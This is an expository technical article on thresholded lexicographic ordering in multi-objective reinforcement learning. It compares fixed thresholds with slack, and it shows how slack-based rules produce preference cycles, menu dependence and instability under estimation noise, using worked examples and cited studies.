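# Thresholded Lexicographic Ordering in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Its Intransitivity

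## Ranked objectives and the two ways to allow a tolerance

Thresholded lexicographic ordering is a way for an artificial agent to rank its options when it has several objectives of unequal importance. It comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect several kinds of numerical reward. Lexicographic ordering works like a dictionary, which sorts words by their first letter and uses later letters only to break ties. The agent compares two options on its most important objective and turns to the next one only if they tie. Thresholding relaxes this rule by treating some unequal values as ties, so that a lower objective can decide. A route planner that ranks speed above comfort could then choose a drive that is ten seconds slower but much less tiring.

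Some definitions of tolerance, but not all, allow options to beat one another in a circle, which leaves the agent with no best choice. The literature has two ways for a designer to specify a tolerable loss.

### The decision problem

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. In a multi-objective MDP the reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) defines a multi-objective MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities, a distribution over starting states, a vector-valued reward function and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1.

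A policy assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Its discounted return on one objective is the sum of that objective's rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. If γ is 0.9 and the reward is 1 at every step forever, the return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The value vector of a policy is the list of its expected returns, with the most important objective first. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the value vector the agent gets by taking that action and then following a given policy.

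A policy's value vector is an average over many runs, and it can look unlike the result of any single run. A policy that returns (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability has the value vector (2, 2). Vamplew and Foale therefore distinguish two criteria. A designer can judge the average vector, which suits a policy that will run many times, or judge each run separately and average the judgements. The methods discussed here mostly compare average vectors, so a limit on travel time, for example, applies to the average over trips, and individual trips may still exceed it.

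With a single objective, the Bellman equation connects the value of an action now with the values of the actions that follow. For the best attainable Q-values, written Q\*, it reads

Q\*(s, x) = E[ R(s, x, s′) + γ · max over x′ of Q\*(s′, x′) ],

where s is the current state, x the action and s′ the next state. The value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the state that follows. An algorithm that knows the transition probabilities can start from arbitrary guesses, apply the right-hand side over and over, and arrive at the true values. Q-learning, a standard learning method, does the same from samples of experience.

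The equation takes a maximum, which works for single numbers because any two can be ranked. With several objectives, values are vectors, and each of two vectors may be higher on a different objective. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that the optimal one then cannot be identified without further information about priorities. Without that information, the choice can only be narrowed to the Pareto-optimal policies, a usually large set of policies for which no alternative does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one.

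Value vectors can be compared by turning each one into a single number, most commonly with a weighted sum. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, identify its main advantage as the fact that weighted rewards still add up over time, so standard algorithms work unchanged. Weights also make sense when all the objectives are measured in the same unit, such as money. But setting exchange rates between money, time and carbon emissions takes a good deal of domain knowledge, and a weighted sum can reach only part of the Pareto-optimal set. Ranking the objectives requires less knowledge, because the designer only has to state which objective matters more.

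### Strict order and its rigidity

A strict lexicographic order ranks two value vectors by the first objective on which they differ, however small the difference. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the corresponding goal for a learning agent, which is to maximise the first reward signal, then the second without giving up any of the first, and so on down the list.

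Suppose one policy has the value vector (10, 0) and another has (9.999, 1000). The strict order picks (10, 0), because no gain on the second objective can make up for any loss on the first. The second objective matters only when the first is exactly tied. *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) recognises this limit and recommends such orderings mainly for problems with several optimal solutions, where a further criterion can choose among them. When an algorithm estimates real-valued returns from noisy experience, exact ties are rare, so the lower objectives have almost no effect on the choice.

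Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, use the example of a semi-autonomous car whose driver cares about both travel time and the effort of manual driving. They argue that a strict order can be "too rigid", because an agent that puts safety first and cost second must refuse even a large saving that carries a minimal risk. In their model, the car can drive itself on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour, and a human has to drive on the rest. The ranking changes with the driver's state. When the driver is tired, low fatigue comes first and the agent may give up none of it. When the driver is attentive, travel time comes first, but the agent may add up to 10 seconds to the expected time to favour roads where the car can drive itself.

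Wray and colleagues ran the model on street maps of ten cities, with a probability of 0.1 that an attentive driver becomes tired along the way. In their example from central Boston, the policy takes a more direct route while the driver is attentive and a longer one on which the car drives itself once the driver is tired. The case explains well why a designer would want a tolerance, but the figures they give for the ten cities are computation times, so it offers little guidance on how large the tolerance should be.

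In *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) applied the same device to AI safety. They used it to limit how much worse an agent may do at its assigned task in order to avoid negative side effects, such as splashing a pedestrian by crossing a puddle at speed.

### A fixed level or a distance from the best

Tercan and Prabhu use a traveller's requirements to illustrate two kinds of tolerance. "I need to get there in 30 minutes" sets a fixed threshold, while "I need to get there at most 20% slower than the fastest I could" allows slack.

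A fixed threshold, written τ, is a number set in advance above which any further improvement in an objective is ignored. The agent replaces each value v on that objective with min(v, τ) before comparing values. Larger values are better throughout, so travel times are negative and the 30-minute threshold becomes τ = −30. Trips of 22 and 28 minutes both count as −30, so they tie and the next objective decides between them. A trip of 35 minutes keeps its value of −35 and ranks below both.

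Gábor and colleagues introduced thresholds to reinforcement learning with the example of a hungry ass between two plates of food. If the ass walks to one plate, someone may steal the food from the other. It is too greedy to accept any theft, so it stays where it is and starves. Their compromise lets the ass minimise the number of stolen plates, provided that it eats enough to survive. Ties are rare under a strict order, but they cut off the value of food at the critical amount, so all policies that keep the ass alive tie on the first objective and the number of thefts decides among them.

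Slack, written δ, is the loss tolerated on a higher objective, measured from that objective's optimal value and not from a fixed level. Wray and colleagues introduced it to multi-objective MDPs, with a separate δ for each objective. Their δ is in the objective's units, so a percentage like the traveller's 20% has to be converted. If the fastest trip takes 25 minutes, 20% is a slack of 5 minutes. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) still uses slack, in an algorithm that optimises one objective after another and allows only a small loss on those already optimised.

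On a day when the fastest possible trip takes 25 minutes, the traveller's two requests come to the same thing. On other days they come apart:

| Fastest possible trip | Trips that a 30-minute threshold treats as good enough | Trips within 20% of the fastest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | up to 30 minutes | up to 12 minutes |
| 25 minutes | up to 30 minutes | up to 30 minutes |
| 40 minutes | none | up to 48 minutes |

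On a clear road, the threshold allows the agent to triple the travel time for a slightly more comfortable ride, while slack allows two extra minutes. In heavy traffic, no trip meets the threshold. Values below the threshold count in full, so the agent takes the fastest route regardless of comfort, whereas slack would still allow it to add 8 minutes for a more comfortable ride.

A threshold can also be checked without knowing the alternatives. Anyone can tell whether a 28-minute trip meets it without knowing what other routes exist. A slack of 5 minutes, however, requires the designer to choose a reference time that the trip may exceed by 5 minutes. This could be the best time that any policy achieves from the starting point, the time for the best action available in the current state, or the time for the other option when two are compared. Each choice gives a rule that behaves differently.

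The literature often conflates the two kinds of tolerance. Wray and colleagues cite the 1998 paper on the hungry ass as a source of "other forms of slack", although the critical amount of food in that paper is a fixed level. Li and Czarnecki, in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), define thresholded lexicographic Q-learning through a minimum admissible value for each objective, with the same min(v, τ) formula. But Tercan and Prabhu point out that the variant developed for the driving agent replaces the static thresholds with slack. The word "thresholded" in a title therefore doesn't show which kind of tolerance a method uses, and the guarantees that hold for one kind may fail for the other.

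### Why a comparison needs a best element

Before choosing a particular ordering, Gábor and colleagues decided that it should compare any two policies and be transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. An ordering with both properties is a weak order, which ranks options from best to worst and allows ties. The strict lexicographic order is a weak order, and it remains one when fixed thresholds are added, but some rules based on slack do not produce a weak order.

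The most damaging failure of transitivity is a preference cycle, in which each option is beaten by another: x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x. Gábor and colleagues define an optimal policy as one that compares favourably with every other policy. No option in a cycle meets that definition, so the agent's problem has no solution.

A program will still return an answer, with no error message. The usual way to find a maximum is to go through the options one by one, keeping the better of the current choice and the next option. This works if the comparison is a weak order, because transitivity ensures that the final choice is at least as good as everything discarded. On the cycle, if the options come in the order x, y, z, the program keeps x over y and then drops x for z. In the order y, z, x, it keeps y over z and then drops y for x. With a cycle of three, it always ends up with the option it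 examined last, so the agent's behaviour depends on how the list happens to be ordered.

Learning algorithms can meet this problem at many points, since the Bellman equation takes a maximum in every state. An algorithm that repeatedly swaps its policy for a better one can also cycle forever, even though every swap looks like an improvement. A full weak order would prevent this, but a weaker condition is enough. If a finite set of options has no cycles, at least one option is unbeaten.

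### Three actions

A small example is enough to compare the different tolerances. An agent in a single state can take one of three actions, each of which ends the episode. Their value vectors are

a = (10, 1), b = (9.2, 2), c = (8.4, 3).

Moving from a to b, or from b to c, lowers the first objective by 0.8 and raises the second by 1. All three actions are Pareto-optimal, since none is at least as good as another on both objectives. No weighted sum can single out b, because c scores highest if a unit of the second objective is worth more than 0.8 units of the first, a scores highest if it is worth less, and all three tie at exactly 0.8. The strict lexicographic order picks a, and would still pick it if c scored 3,000 on the second objective.

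The agent's designer considers that too rigid and allows a slack of δ = 1 on the first objective, so the agent may lose up to 1 there to improve the second.

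## Comparing two options within a tolerance: how preference cycles arise

The simplest way to apply this slack is to compare the actions two at a time. Write x₁ and x₂ for the values of an option x on the first and second objectives. Under the pairwise slack rule, x beats y if either

- x₁ − y₁ > δ, or
- |x₁ − y₁| ≤ δ and x₂ > y₂.

A lead of more than δ on the first objective settles the comparison. Any smaller gap counts as a tie, and the option with the higher second value wins. With more than two objectives, each one except the last has its own δ, and the agent works down the list until it finds a gap that exceeds the slack. With δ = 1, the three actions compare as follows:

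| Pair | Gap on the first objective | Deciding objective | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.8 | second | b |
| b and c | 0.8 | second | c |
| a and c | 1.6 | first | a |

So b beats a, c beats b, and a beats c. The agent has no best action because each one loses to another, even though every individual comparison follows the designer's rule.

No value of δ makes the agent choose b, although b is probably what the designer had in mind, since it gives up 0.8 of the permitted 1 on the first objective and doubles the second. If δ is below 0.8, no two actions tie on the first objective, and the agent chooses a, as it would under the strict order. If δ is 1.6 or more, all three tie and it chooses c. Every value in between produces the cycle.

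Engineers still use this kind of comparison. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) describes a search for small changes to an input that would alter a classifier's decision. The search treats one solution as substantially better than another only when they differ by more than a user-set tolerance, and counts smaller differences as ties. Skalse and colleagues instead measure slack from the best value still attainable, and this rule has different faults.

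### "Close enough" is not transitive

Half of the explanation for the cycle needs only one objective. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped the usual assumption that indifference is transitive. That assumption requires people to tell apart any two unequal values, however close, and they can't. In Luce's example, a person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. The person is given 401 cups that range from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. They can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so they are indifferent between them, but they still prefer the first cup to the last.

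Luce called this structure a semiorder. In its simplest form, one option is clearly better than another when its value is higher by more than a fixed δ, and otherwise the two are close enough to count as equal. "Clearly better" is transitive, because if x exceeds y by more than δ and y exceeds z by more than δ, then x exceeds z by more than 2δ. "Close enough" is not transitive. With δ = 1, 10 is close enough to 9.2, and 9.2 is close enough to 8.4, but 10 and 8.4 are 1.6 apart.

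With a single objective this does little harm. "Clearly better" is transitive, so no cycle can form. A program that goes through a list and replaces its current option only with a clearly better one will finish within δ of the best value, whatever the order of the list. When the program reaches the best option, it either adopts that option or already has one within δ of it, and it never moves to a lower value afterwards.

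### How a second objective closes the circle

When two options are within the tolerance on the first objective, the agent chooses between them by the second. In the example, the second objective rises as the first falls, so the agent prefers whichever of two close options has the lower first value. It therefore prefers b to a and c to b. But a and c differ by more than the tolerance on the first objective, so the agent prefers a to c.

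Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described the same rule, which he called a lexicographic semiorder, and the same kind of three-option cycle. He imagined an employer who cares far more about intelligence than about experience. The employer knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable, so he treats candidates within 3 points of each other as equally bright and picks the more experienced one. Suppose three candidates have IQs of 124, 122 and 120, and those with lower scores have more experience. The second candidate beats the first on experience, and the third beats the second on experience, but the first beats the third on IQ because their scores differ by 4 points.

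The employer has good reason not to let a difference that may be pure noise decide the choice, and so does a learning agent that estimates values from noisy experience. But two differences that are each within the tolerance can add up to one that exceeds it, which the agent then treats as real.

A designer could soften the cut-off so that small differences on the first objective count for little instead of nothing, but a theorem by Tversky shows that such a rule is transitive only if it ranks options as a weighted sum would, with no tolerance. The theorem covers rules that take the difference between two options on each objective, pass it through an increasing function, and add up the results. The hard tolerance is a limiting case in which one of the functions is flat near zero. With three or more objectives, a rule of this kind is transitive only if every function is linear. With two objectives,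 the functions may be curved, but they must have the same shape apart from a change of unit, which also produces the same ranking as a weighted sum.

*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022), a paper aimed at reinforcement learning, states the problem explicitly. It presents a method for inferring ranked rewards from observed choices. The model has a slack for each reward, but it also includes randomness. A lead equal to the slack has a 50% chance of counting as significant, and larger leads have a higher chance. The paper shows that preferences based on one reward with a tolerance are transitive, but preferences based on two ranked rewards can be intransitive. Its example uses the points (−0.6, 2), (0, 0) and (0.6, −2), with a slack of 1 on each reward. Without the randomness, these points form a cycle just as a, b and c do, because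 a gap of 0.6 is within the slack and a gap of 1.2 is not.

The paper also claims that each point wins its comparison in the cycle with a probability above 0.5 at the chosen level of randomness. However, its formula gives about 0.48 for two of the three comparisons, because part of the probability goes to indifference. Each point is still more likely to win than to lose, since the opposite choice in those two comparisons has a probability of about 0.42.

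Hüyük and colleagues also fitted their model to about 2.45 million observed preferences in the allocation of donor livers in the United States. The fitted model puts a patient's need first and the expected benefit of a transplant second, both measured in days of survival. It favors the needier patient whenever the difference in need exceeds about 65 days. Suppose there are three patients, each with 40 days less need and 100 days more expected benefit than the one before. Under the model, the second patient is preferred to the first with a probability of about 0.58, and so is the third to the second, but the first is preferred to the third with a probability of about 0.55. The model may not describe how doctors and allocation systems decide, but an agent trained on preferences like these could end up with an unintended preference cycle.

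### Tversky's experiment and a challenge to it

Tversky also tested whether people choose in this way. He used five gambles, which ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00 and otherwise paid nothing. Each 25-cent drop in payoff raised the probability of winning by 1/24. The cards showed the payoff as a number but the probability only as a sector of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. He expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by payoff and between distant ones by probability.

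Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took part in a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. For six of the eight, the majority choices were intransitive, and the result was statistically significant for five by Tversky's test. One participant took the higher payoff in 75% to 85% of the choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one 85% of the time. Another said he went by payoff when the difference was small and by probability when it was big. Tversky asked him whether this might make his choices intransitive, and he said he did not think so but was not sure.

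In a separate session with 36 students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability. A tolerance would explain this, since larger steps are less likely to fall within it.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), dispute that such data show intransitive preferences. A person may rank three options x, y, z on one day, y, z, x on the next and z, x, y on the third, and each of these rankings is transitive. If the three rankings occur equally often, the person chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x two-thirds of the time each. The researchers therefore tested whether a changing mix of transitive rankings could have produced Tversky's data, and found a significant departure for only one of the eight participants. When they repeated the experiment with 18 students and no screening, again only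 one departed significantly on the updated version of Tversky's gambles.

The dispute is still open. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) used Tversky's data and four replications to compare two models that can produce intransitive choices. One model is based on a threshold, and the other weighs all the differences against each other. For two-thirds of the participants for whom they could make predictions, one of these models predicted intransitive majority choices and fitted the data best.

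The evidence about people is hard to interpret because their choices vary from one occasion to the next. But a program that applies the pairwise slack rule to fixed values will produce the cycle every time it compares options like a, b and c.

### What a cycle does to a search

As with any cycle of three, a program that keeps the best action so far ends up with the one it examines last:

| Order of examination | Kept after two actions | Final choice |
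|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | b | c |
| a, c, b | a | b |
| c, b, a | c | a |

This happens because each action in the cycle beats exactly one of the others, so the remaining action always beats the winner of the first comparison. Shuffling the list would remove the bias towards any particular order, but it would also make the choice random, with each action having a one-in-three chance.

Longer lists can also lead to larger losses on the first objective. Suppose the example continues with (7.6, 4), (6.8, 5) and so on, with each option scoring 0.8 lower on the first objective and 1 higher on the second. Each option beats the one before it, so a program that compares them in this order accepts every replacement. After n replacements, the first value has fallen to 10 − 0.8n. The program holds (2, 11) after ten replacements and (−70, 101) after a hundred. The slack limits only the loss at each step,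 so the total loss can grow for as long as the chain continues.

In a direct comparison, a would beat (2, 11), because the gap of 8 in the first objective exceeds the slack of 1. But the program dropped a at the first step and stores only its current choice. If it goes through the same eleven options in reverse, it ends with a. The final value of the first objective is therefore 10 or 2 depending on the order of the list, even though that objective is meant to take priority.

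A smaller δ rules out the larger steps, but a chain of smaller ones can still go on indefinitely. Cycles can also arise when the steps are small. If δ is still 1 and each option scores 0.1 lower than the previous one on the first objective and 1 higher on the second, the first, sixth and twelfth options are (10, 1), (9.5, 6) and (8.9, 12). On the first objective, the sixth option is 0.5 below the first and 0.6 above the twelfth, both within the slack, but the first and twelfth differ by 1.1, so the three form a cycle.

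Drift is a particular risk for algorithms that search by making small changes. They mostly compare the current option with its neighbours, so they may never return to the distant option that would reveal the accumulated loss. *HyperTime* (2023) chooses the settings of a machine-learning model with a search of this general kind, called LexiFlow, which starts from one configuration and moves to nearby ones through pairwise lexicographic comparisons with optional tolerances. But LexiFlow also records the configurations it has tried and uses them to update its comparison targets. Its decisions therefore depend on more than the two configurations being compared, and the drift derived here for the plain pairwise rule may not apply to it.

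### When no cycle can occur

The pairwise slack rule produces no cycles when the first-objective values fall into groups such that values in the same group differ by at most δ and values in different groups differ by more than δ. Options in the same group then tie on the first objective and are compared on the second, while any option in a higher group beats any option in a lower one. This is a strict lexicographic order with the group's rank in place of the first value, so it is a weak order and has no cycles. With more objectives, it is enough that the values on every objective with a slack fall into groups of this kind.

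The values 10, 9.2 and 8.4 fail the test. Since 9.2 is within 1 of both the others, all three would have to share a group, but 10 and 8.4 are too far apart. If c scored 8 on the first objective instead of 8.4, a and b would form one group and c another. Then b would beat a, both would beat c, and b would be the best action.

Failing the test doesn't always produce a cycle. If the options that score higher on the first objective also score higher on the second, the ranking is transitive. But whenever the first-objective values don't form the groups the test requires, some three of them are spaced like those of a, b and c, with the middle value within the slack of both others but the highest and lowest further apart than the slack. Those three options form a cycle if their second-objective values rise as their first-objective values fall. The test is therefore the weakest condition on the first-objective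 values alone that rules out cycles for every possible set of second-objective values.

Some tasks do have separated values. Suppose a delivery robot scores between 95 and 100 for a completed delivery, depending on its speed, and between 0 and 3 for a failed one. A slack of 5 lets it give up some speed for a lower-priority objective without treating a failure as good enough.

A designer can also group the values by fixing boundaries in advance and treating all values between two boundaries as equal. This guarantees a transitive ranking, but the agent's choice then depends on where the boundaries lie. With boundaries at whole numbers, a, b and c fall into three different groups, and the agent chooses a. With boundaries at 8.1, 9.1 and 10.1, a and b share a group, and the agent chooses b. Two values only 0.01 apart may also be on opposite sides of a boundary, so the agent no longer tolerates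 every loss of up to δ.

Natural gaps between groups are also fragile, because an agent that may act at random can fill them. Suppose b is not available. If the agent chooses between a and c by tossing a fair coin, its average result is (9.2, 2), exactly the value vector of b, and the cycle returns. By changing the odds, the agent can reach any first-objective value between those of two policies. When the options include all such mixtures, no gaps remain, so the grouping works only if the entire range fits within δ and forms a single group. Every policy then ties on the first objective, which no longer affects the choice.

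## Filtering by distance from the best action: a choice that depends on the alternatives

A slack filter measures every action from the best one available, so it never has to compare actions in pairs. It starts with all the actions the agent can take in its current state and works down the list of objectives:

1. Find the highest Q-value on the current objective among the remaining actions.
2. Drop every action that falls short of that value by more than δ.
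3. Repeat both steps for the next objective, with its own δ.
4. On the last objective, choose the action with the highest value.

In the running example, the best first value is 10 and δ is 1, so the cut-off is 9. The filter keeps a and b, drops c, and picks b because its second value is higher. The pairwise rule could not single out b at any value of δ.

The filter always returns an answer, because each round keeps the best remaining action on its objective. The order of the list doesn't matter, except when actions tie exactly. In a single decision, the agent's value on the first objective is at most δ below the best available. On the long chain of options that led the pairwise rule from (10, 1) down to (2, 11), the filter picks (9.2, 2) regardless of their order.

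Skalse and colleagues build a family of learning algorithms on this filter. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* applies it in every state when planning with known probabilities. The filter has to check each action, so it works only with a finite list, as *LPPG-RL* (2025) notes. A designer who wants to control a steering angle must first choose which angles to list, and this choice can affect the outcome in unexpected ways.

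### A simulated car and a simulated taxi

In *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Li and Czarnecki applied the filter to a simulated car, using neural networks to estimate the Q-values. They chose slack over fixed thresholds partly because such estimates can be far from the true values. Slack depends only on differences between the actions' estimated values, so an error that shifts all the estimates equally has no effect. They also wanted to avoid the method of Gábor and colleagues, which clips values at τ during learning. They show that this clipping adds bias unless the network's noise stays below (1 − 1/γ)τ, which is only about 0.002 for τ = −0.2 and γ = 0.99.

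The car had nine actions, such as braking hard, keeping its speed or changing to the left lane. A hand-written rule first removed impossible lane changes. Safety came next, with a reward of −1 for colliding, or for being less than three seconds from a collision and still closing in. Traffic rules were third, and another hand-written rule dealt with comfort and speed. The slack on safety was 0.2 during training, and the researchers adjusted it by hand before the tests. If a drive could contain only one dangerous event and we ignore discounting, a slack of 0.2 would allow a risk up to 20 percentage points above the lowest available.

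After up to 30 hours of training, the researchers tested three models in 1,000 random episodes at an intersection:

| Model | Collisions | Failures to yield | Turning from the wrong lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weighted reward | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Slack filter | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Slack filter with a safety estimate for each nearby vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The filter did much better than the weighted sum, and trying other weights did not significantly improve the weighted sum. But the models with the filter also learned safety and traffic rules separately and used hand-written rules for the other two objectives, so the slack itself may have contributed little. Measuring its contribution would require a comparison with a strict order.

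Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, applied the filter to agents that have to follow legal and social norms. His agent learns two Q-values for each action, one for expected norm violations, counted as negative numbers, and one for the reward from its task. A separate component judges whether the agent has broken a norm, using the arguments of stakeholders such as a taxi company and law enforcement. The basic agent puts violations first in a strict order. For designers who find this too strict, Alcaraz proposes "δ-lexicographic selection", which is the slack filter under another name. He illustrates it with three actions, here called A, B and C:

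| Action | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | −1 | 20 |
| C | −0.2 | 15 |

The strict order picks A. With δ = 0.3, the filter keeps A and C and picks C, which gains 5 units of reward for an expected 0.2 violations.

Alcaraz tested both rules with a taxi that collects passengers on a ten-by-ten grid. The taxi must not drive on the pavement, speed, or stop on the road, although some of these norms have exceptions. In three versions of the task, the agents learned to avoid violations and still earn close to the highest possible reward. The fourth version had a shortcut across a single pavement tile. The agent with a slack of 1 took the shortcut, committing one violation and earning more reward, while the strict agent did not take it. Alcaraz designed this map to show the difference, so the result confirms that the slack works as intended but is little help in choosing its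 size.

The two versions of the filter treat the last objective differently. Alcaraz sets its slack to zero, so the agent takes the best remaining action. Li and Czarnecki's procedure can allow slack there too and then picks at random among the remaining actions. Both versions measure slack from the best action in the current state, which causes the problem described next.

### Removing an action the agent did not choose

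Suppose a is no longer available in the running example. The best first value is now 9.2, so the cut-off falls from 9 to 8.2. Action c now passes the filter, and the agent picks it because it has the best second value. The agent therefore picks b over c when a is available and c over b when it isn't, although it never picks a.

A route planner could behave in the same way. Suppose three routes take 20, 24 and 28 minutes, each slower route is more comfortable, and the slack is 5 minutes. The planner picks the 24-minute route. If roadworks close the 20-minute route, which the driver was not going to use, the planner switches to the 28-minute route and the trip takes four minutes longer.

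This menu dependence violates contraction consistency, which requires that an option chosen from a set also be chosen from any subset containing it. Every weak order meets this condition, because an option at least as good as everything in a set is also at least as good as everything in any subset. Therefore, no weak order can reproduce the filter's choices, and neither can any score that depends only on an action's own value vector.

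The preference cycle remains when the filter is applied to two actions at a time, because it then gives the same result as the pairwise slack rule. A program that filters two actions first and then compares the survivor with the third can therefore end up with any of the three, depending on which pair it starts with.

Alcaraz's example has the same weakness at larger values of δ. At his setting of 0.3, the agent chooses C whether or not A is available. Alcaraz does not examine larger values for this table, but the results follow from his algorithm. For any δ from 0.8 to just under 1, the filter drops B when A is available, because B's expected violation is 1, and the agent picks C. Without A, the best violation value is −0.2, so B is within the slack and the agent picks it for its higher reward. Removing A, the only action with no expected violations, therefore raises the expected violations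 the agent accepts from 0.2 to 1. At these values of δ, the pairwise comparisons also form a cycle, since B beats C, C beats A, and A beats B.

He also suggests setting the slack as a percentage of the range between the best and worst values, which makes the choice depend on the worst action as well. At 25%, violation values from 0 to −1 give a slack of 0.25, and the agent picks C. Removing B shrinks the range to 0.2 and the slack to 0.05, so the agent picks A. With a constant δ and two objectives, removing an unchosen action changes the choice only if that action alone had the best value on the first objective.

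The available actions often change from one state to the next. In Li and Czarnecki's car, the first rule removes a lane change when there is no lane to move into. Suppose the safety values are −0.05 for moving left, −0.15 for slowing down and −0.30 for keeping speed, and all three obey the traffic rules. With a slack of 0.2, the cut-off is −0.25, so the car may move left or slow down. If the comfort rule disfavours lane changes, it slows down. When there is no left lane, slowing down becomes the safest action, the cut-off drops to −0.35, and the car may also keep its speed. Removing the left lane therefore makes a riskier action acceptable, even though slowing down is as safe as before.

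Letting the choice depend on the alternatives is reasonable when the designer cares about the loss relative to what is possible. A traveller who accepts a trip up to 20% slower than the fastest has set a limit that depends on the fastest route, and can reasonably accept a longer trip when that route is closed. This defence is weaker when the first objective measures harm, because a collision is no less serious when all the alternatives are dangerous. It also doesn't help when the list of actions was chosen partly for convenience. Adding a very hard braking action that the car never uses could raise the best safety value and so change which of the other actions it takes.

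People violate contraction consistency too. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), an experiment on choices between lotteries, 33% of participants still violated it in their last 15 decisions. This was the most persistent violation in the study, although compliance had risen by 29 percentage points since the first round. An agent that uses the slack filter would not improve in this way, because its violations follow from the rule and occur even when it knows every value exactly.

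### Small errors in the estimates

A learning agent has only estimates of its Q-values, and slack is meant to make small errors in them harmless. Alcaraz points out that a strict order would discard an action valued at 0.998 in favour of one at 0.999, even if the difference is only due to incomplete learning. The filter prevents this but creates a new sharp boundary δ below the best estimate, and this boundary shifts whenever that estimate changes.

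In the running example, suppose the agent knows every value exactly except the first value of a. Its choice then depends on that one estimate:

| Estimate of a's first value | Choice | True value vector of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| up to 9.4 | c | (8.4, 3) |
| above 9.4 and up to 10.2 | b | (9.2, 2) |
| above 10.2 | a | (10, 1) |

The true value of a is 10, so overestimating it by just over 2% changes the agent's choice from b to a. At the lower boundary, reducing the estimate for a from 9.41 to 9.39 changes the choice from b to c, which is 0.8 worse than b on the first objective, although the estimates for b and c have not changed. If the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the agent chooses b about 72% of the time, a about 25% and c about 2%. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it chooses b about 98% of the time.

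With a single objective, small estimation errors cause only small losses. If every estimate is within e of the true value, the action with the highest estimate is at most 2e worse than the best action. With the slack filter, the loss on the first objective is at most δ + 2e, but the loss on the second has no comparable limit. If b had a second value of 1,000, a slight overestimate of a's first value would still make the agent reject b and lose 999 units of the second objective.

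In *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of instability with a fixed threshold. Their agent flies a two-stage delivery mission and should follow the fastest policy that succeeds at least 88% of the time. To isolate the effect of noise, they had the agent choose one of nine complete policies at the start of each mission, so it only had to learn nine value vectors.

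In 14 of 20 runs, the agent ended up with the correct policy, which succeeds 90% of the time. In three others, it settled on policies with a success rate of 85%, below the threshold. In one run, a policy with a true success rate of 81% had several lucky missions in a row, and the agent temporarily ranked it best. When the researchers gradually reduced the learning rate (the weight of each new experience in the estimate) to zero, all 20 runs ended with the correct policy.

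A slack filter compares each action's estimated value with a cut-off that is also an estimate, so both can be noisy. The cut-off is based on the highest estimate, which tends to be too high, and this makes the filter stricter than intended. Errors that affect all actions equally cancel out, unlike with a fixed threshold. A falling learning rate should also steady the filter unless the true values lie exactly on a boundary, but the choice will still depend on which other actions are available.

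### How the switches enter Q-learning

In Q-learning, an error in one state can spread to earlier states. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate for the last action towards the reward received plus γ times the value of the next state. With one objective, that value is the highest Q-value in the next state, and a small change in the estimates changes it only slightly. With several objectives, the designer has to decide which next action should supply the values.

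Suppose an action with no reward leads to the state with a, b and c, and γ is 0.9. Three kinds of target give different results, depending on whether the estimate of a's first value is correct at 10 or has fallen to 9.3:

| Values used for the next state | Target if the estimate is 10 | Target if the estimate is 9.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The value vector of the action the filter picks | (8.28, 1.8) | (7.56, 2.7) |
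| The best value on each objective among the actions that higher objectives allow | (9, 1.8) | (8.37, 2.7) |
| The best value on each objective separately | (9, 2.7) | (8.37, 2.7) |

The algorithm that Ding and colleagues tested uses the selected action's vector as its target, although it selects with a fixed threshold. With a slack filter, both parts of such a target jump when the choice changes from b to c. If the choice keeps changing, the estimate drifts between the two vectors and matches neither. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests a remedy for a related problem, in which an agent picks at random among equally rated actions. It always breaks ties in the same way, for example in favour of the lowest-numbered action. This would not help here, because b and c are not tied at the boundary, where a tiny change in the cut-off lets c through or excludes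 it.

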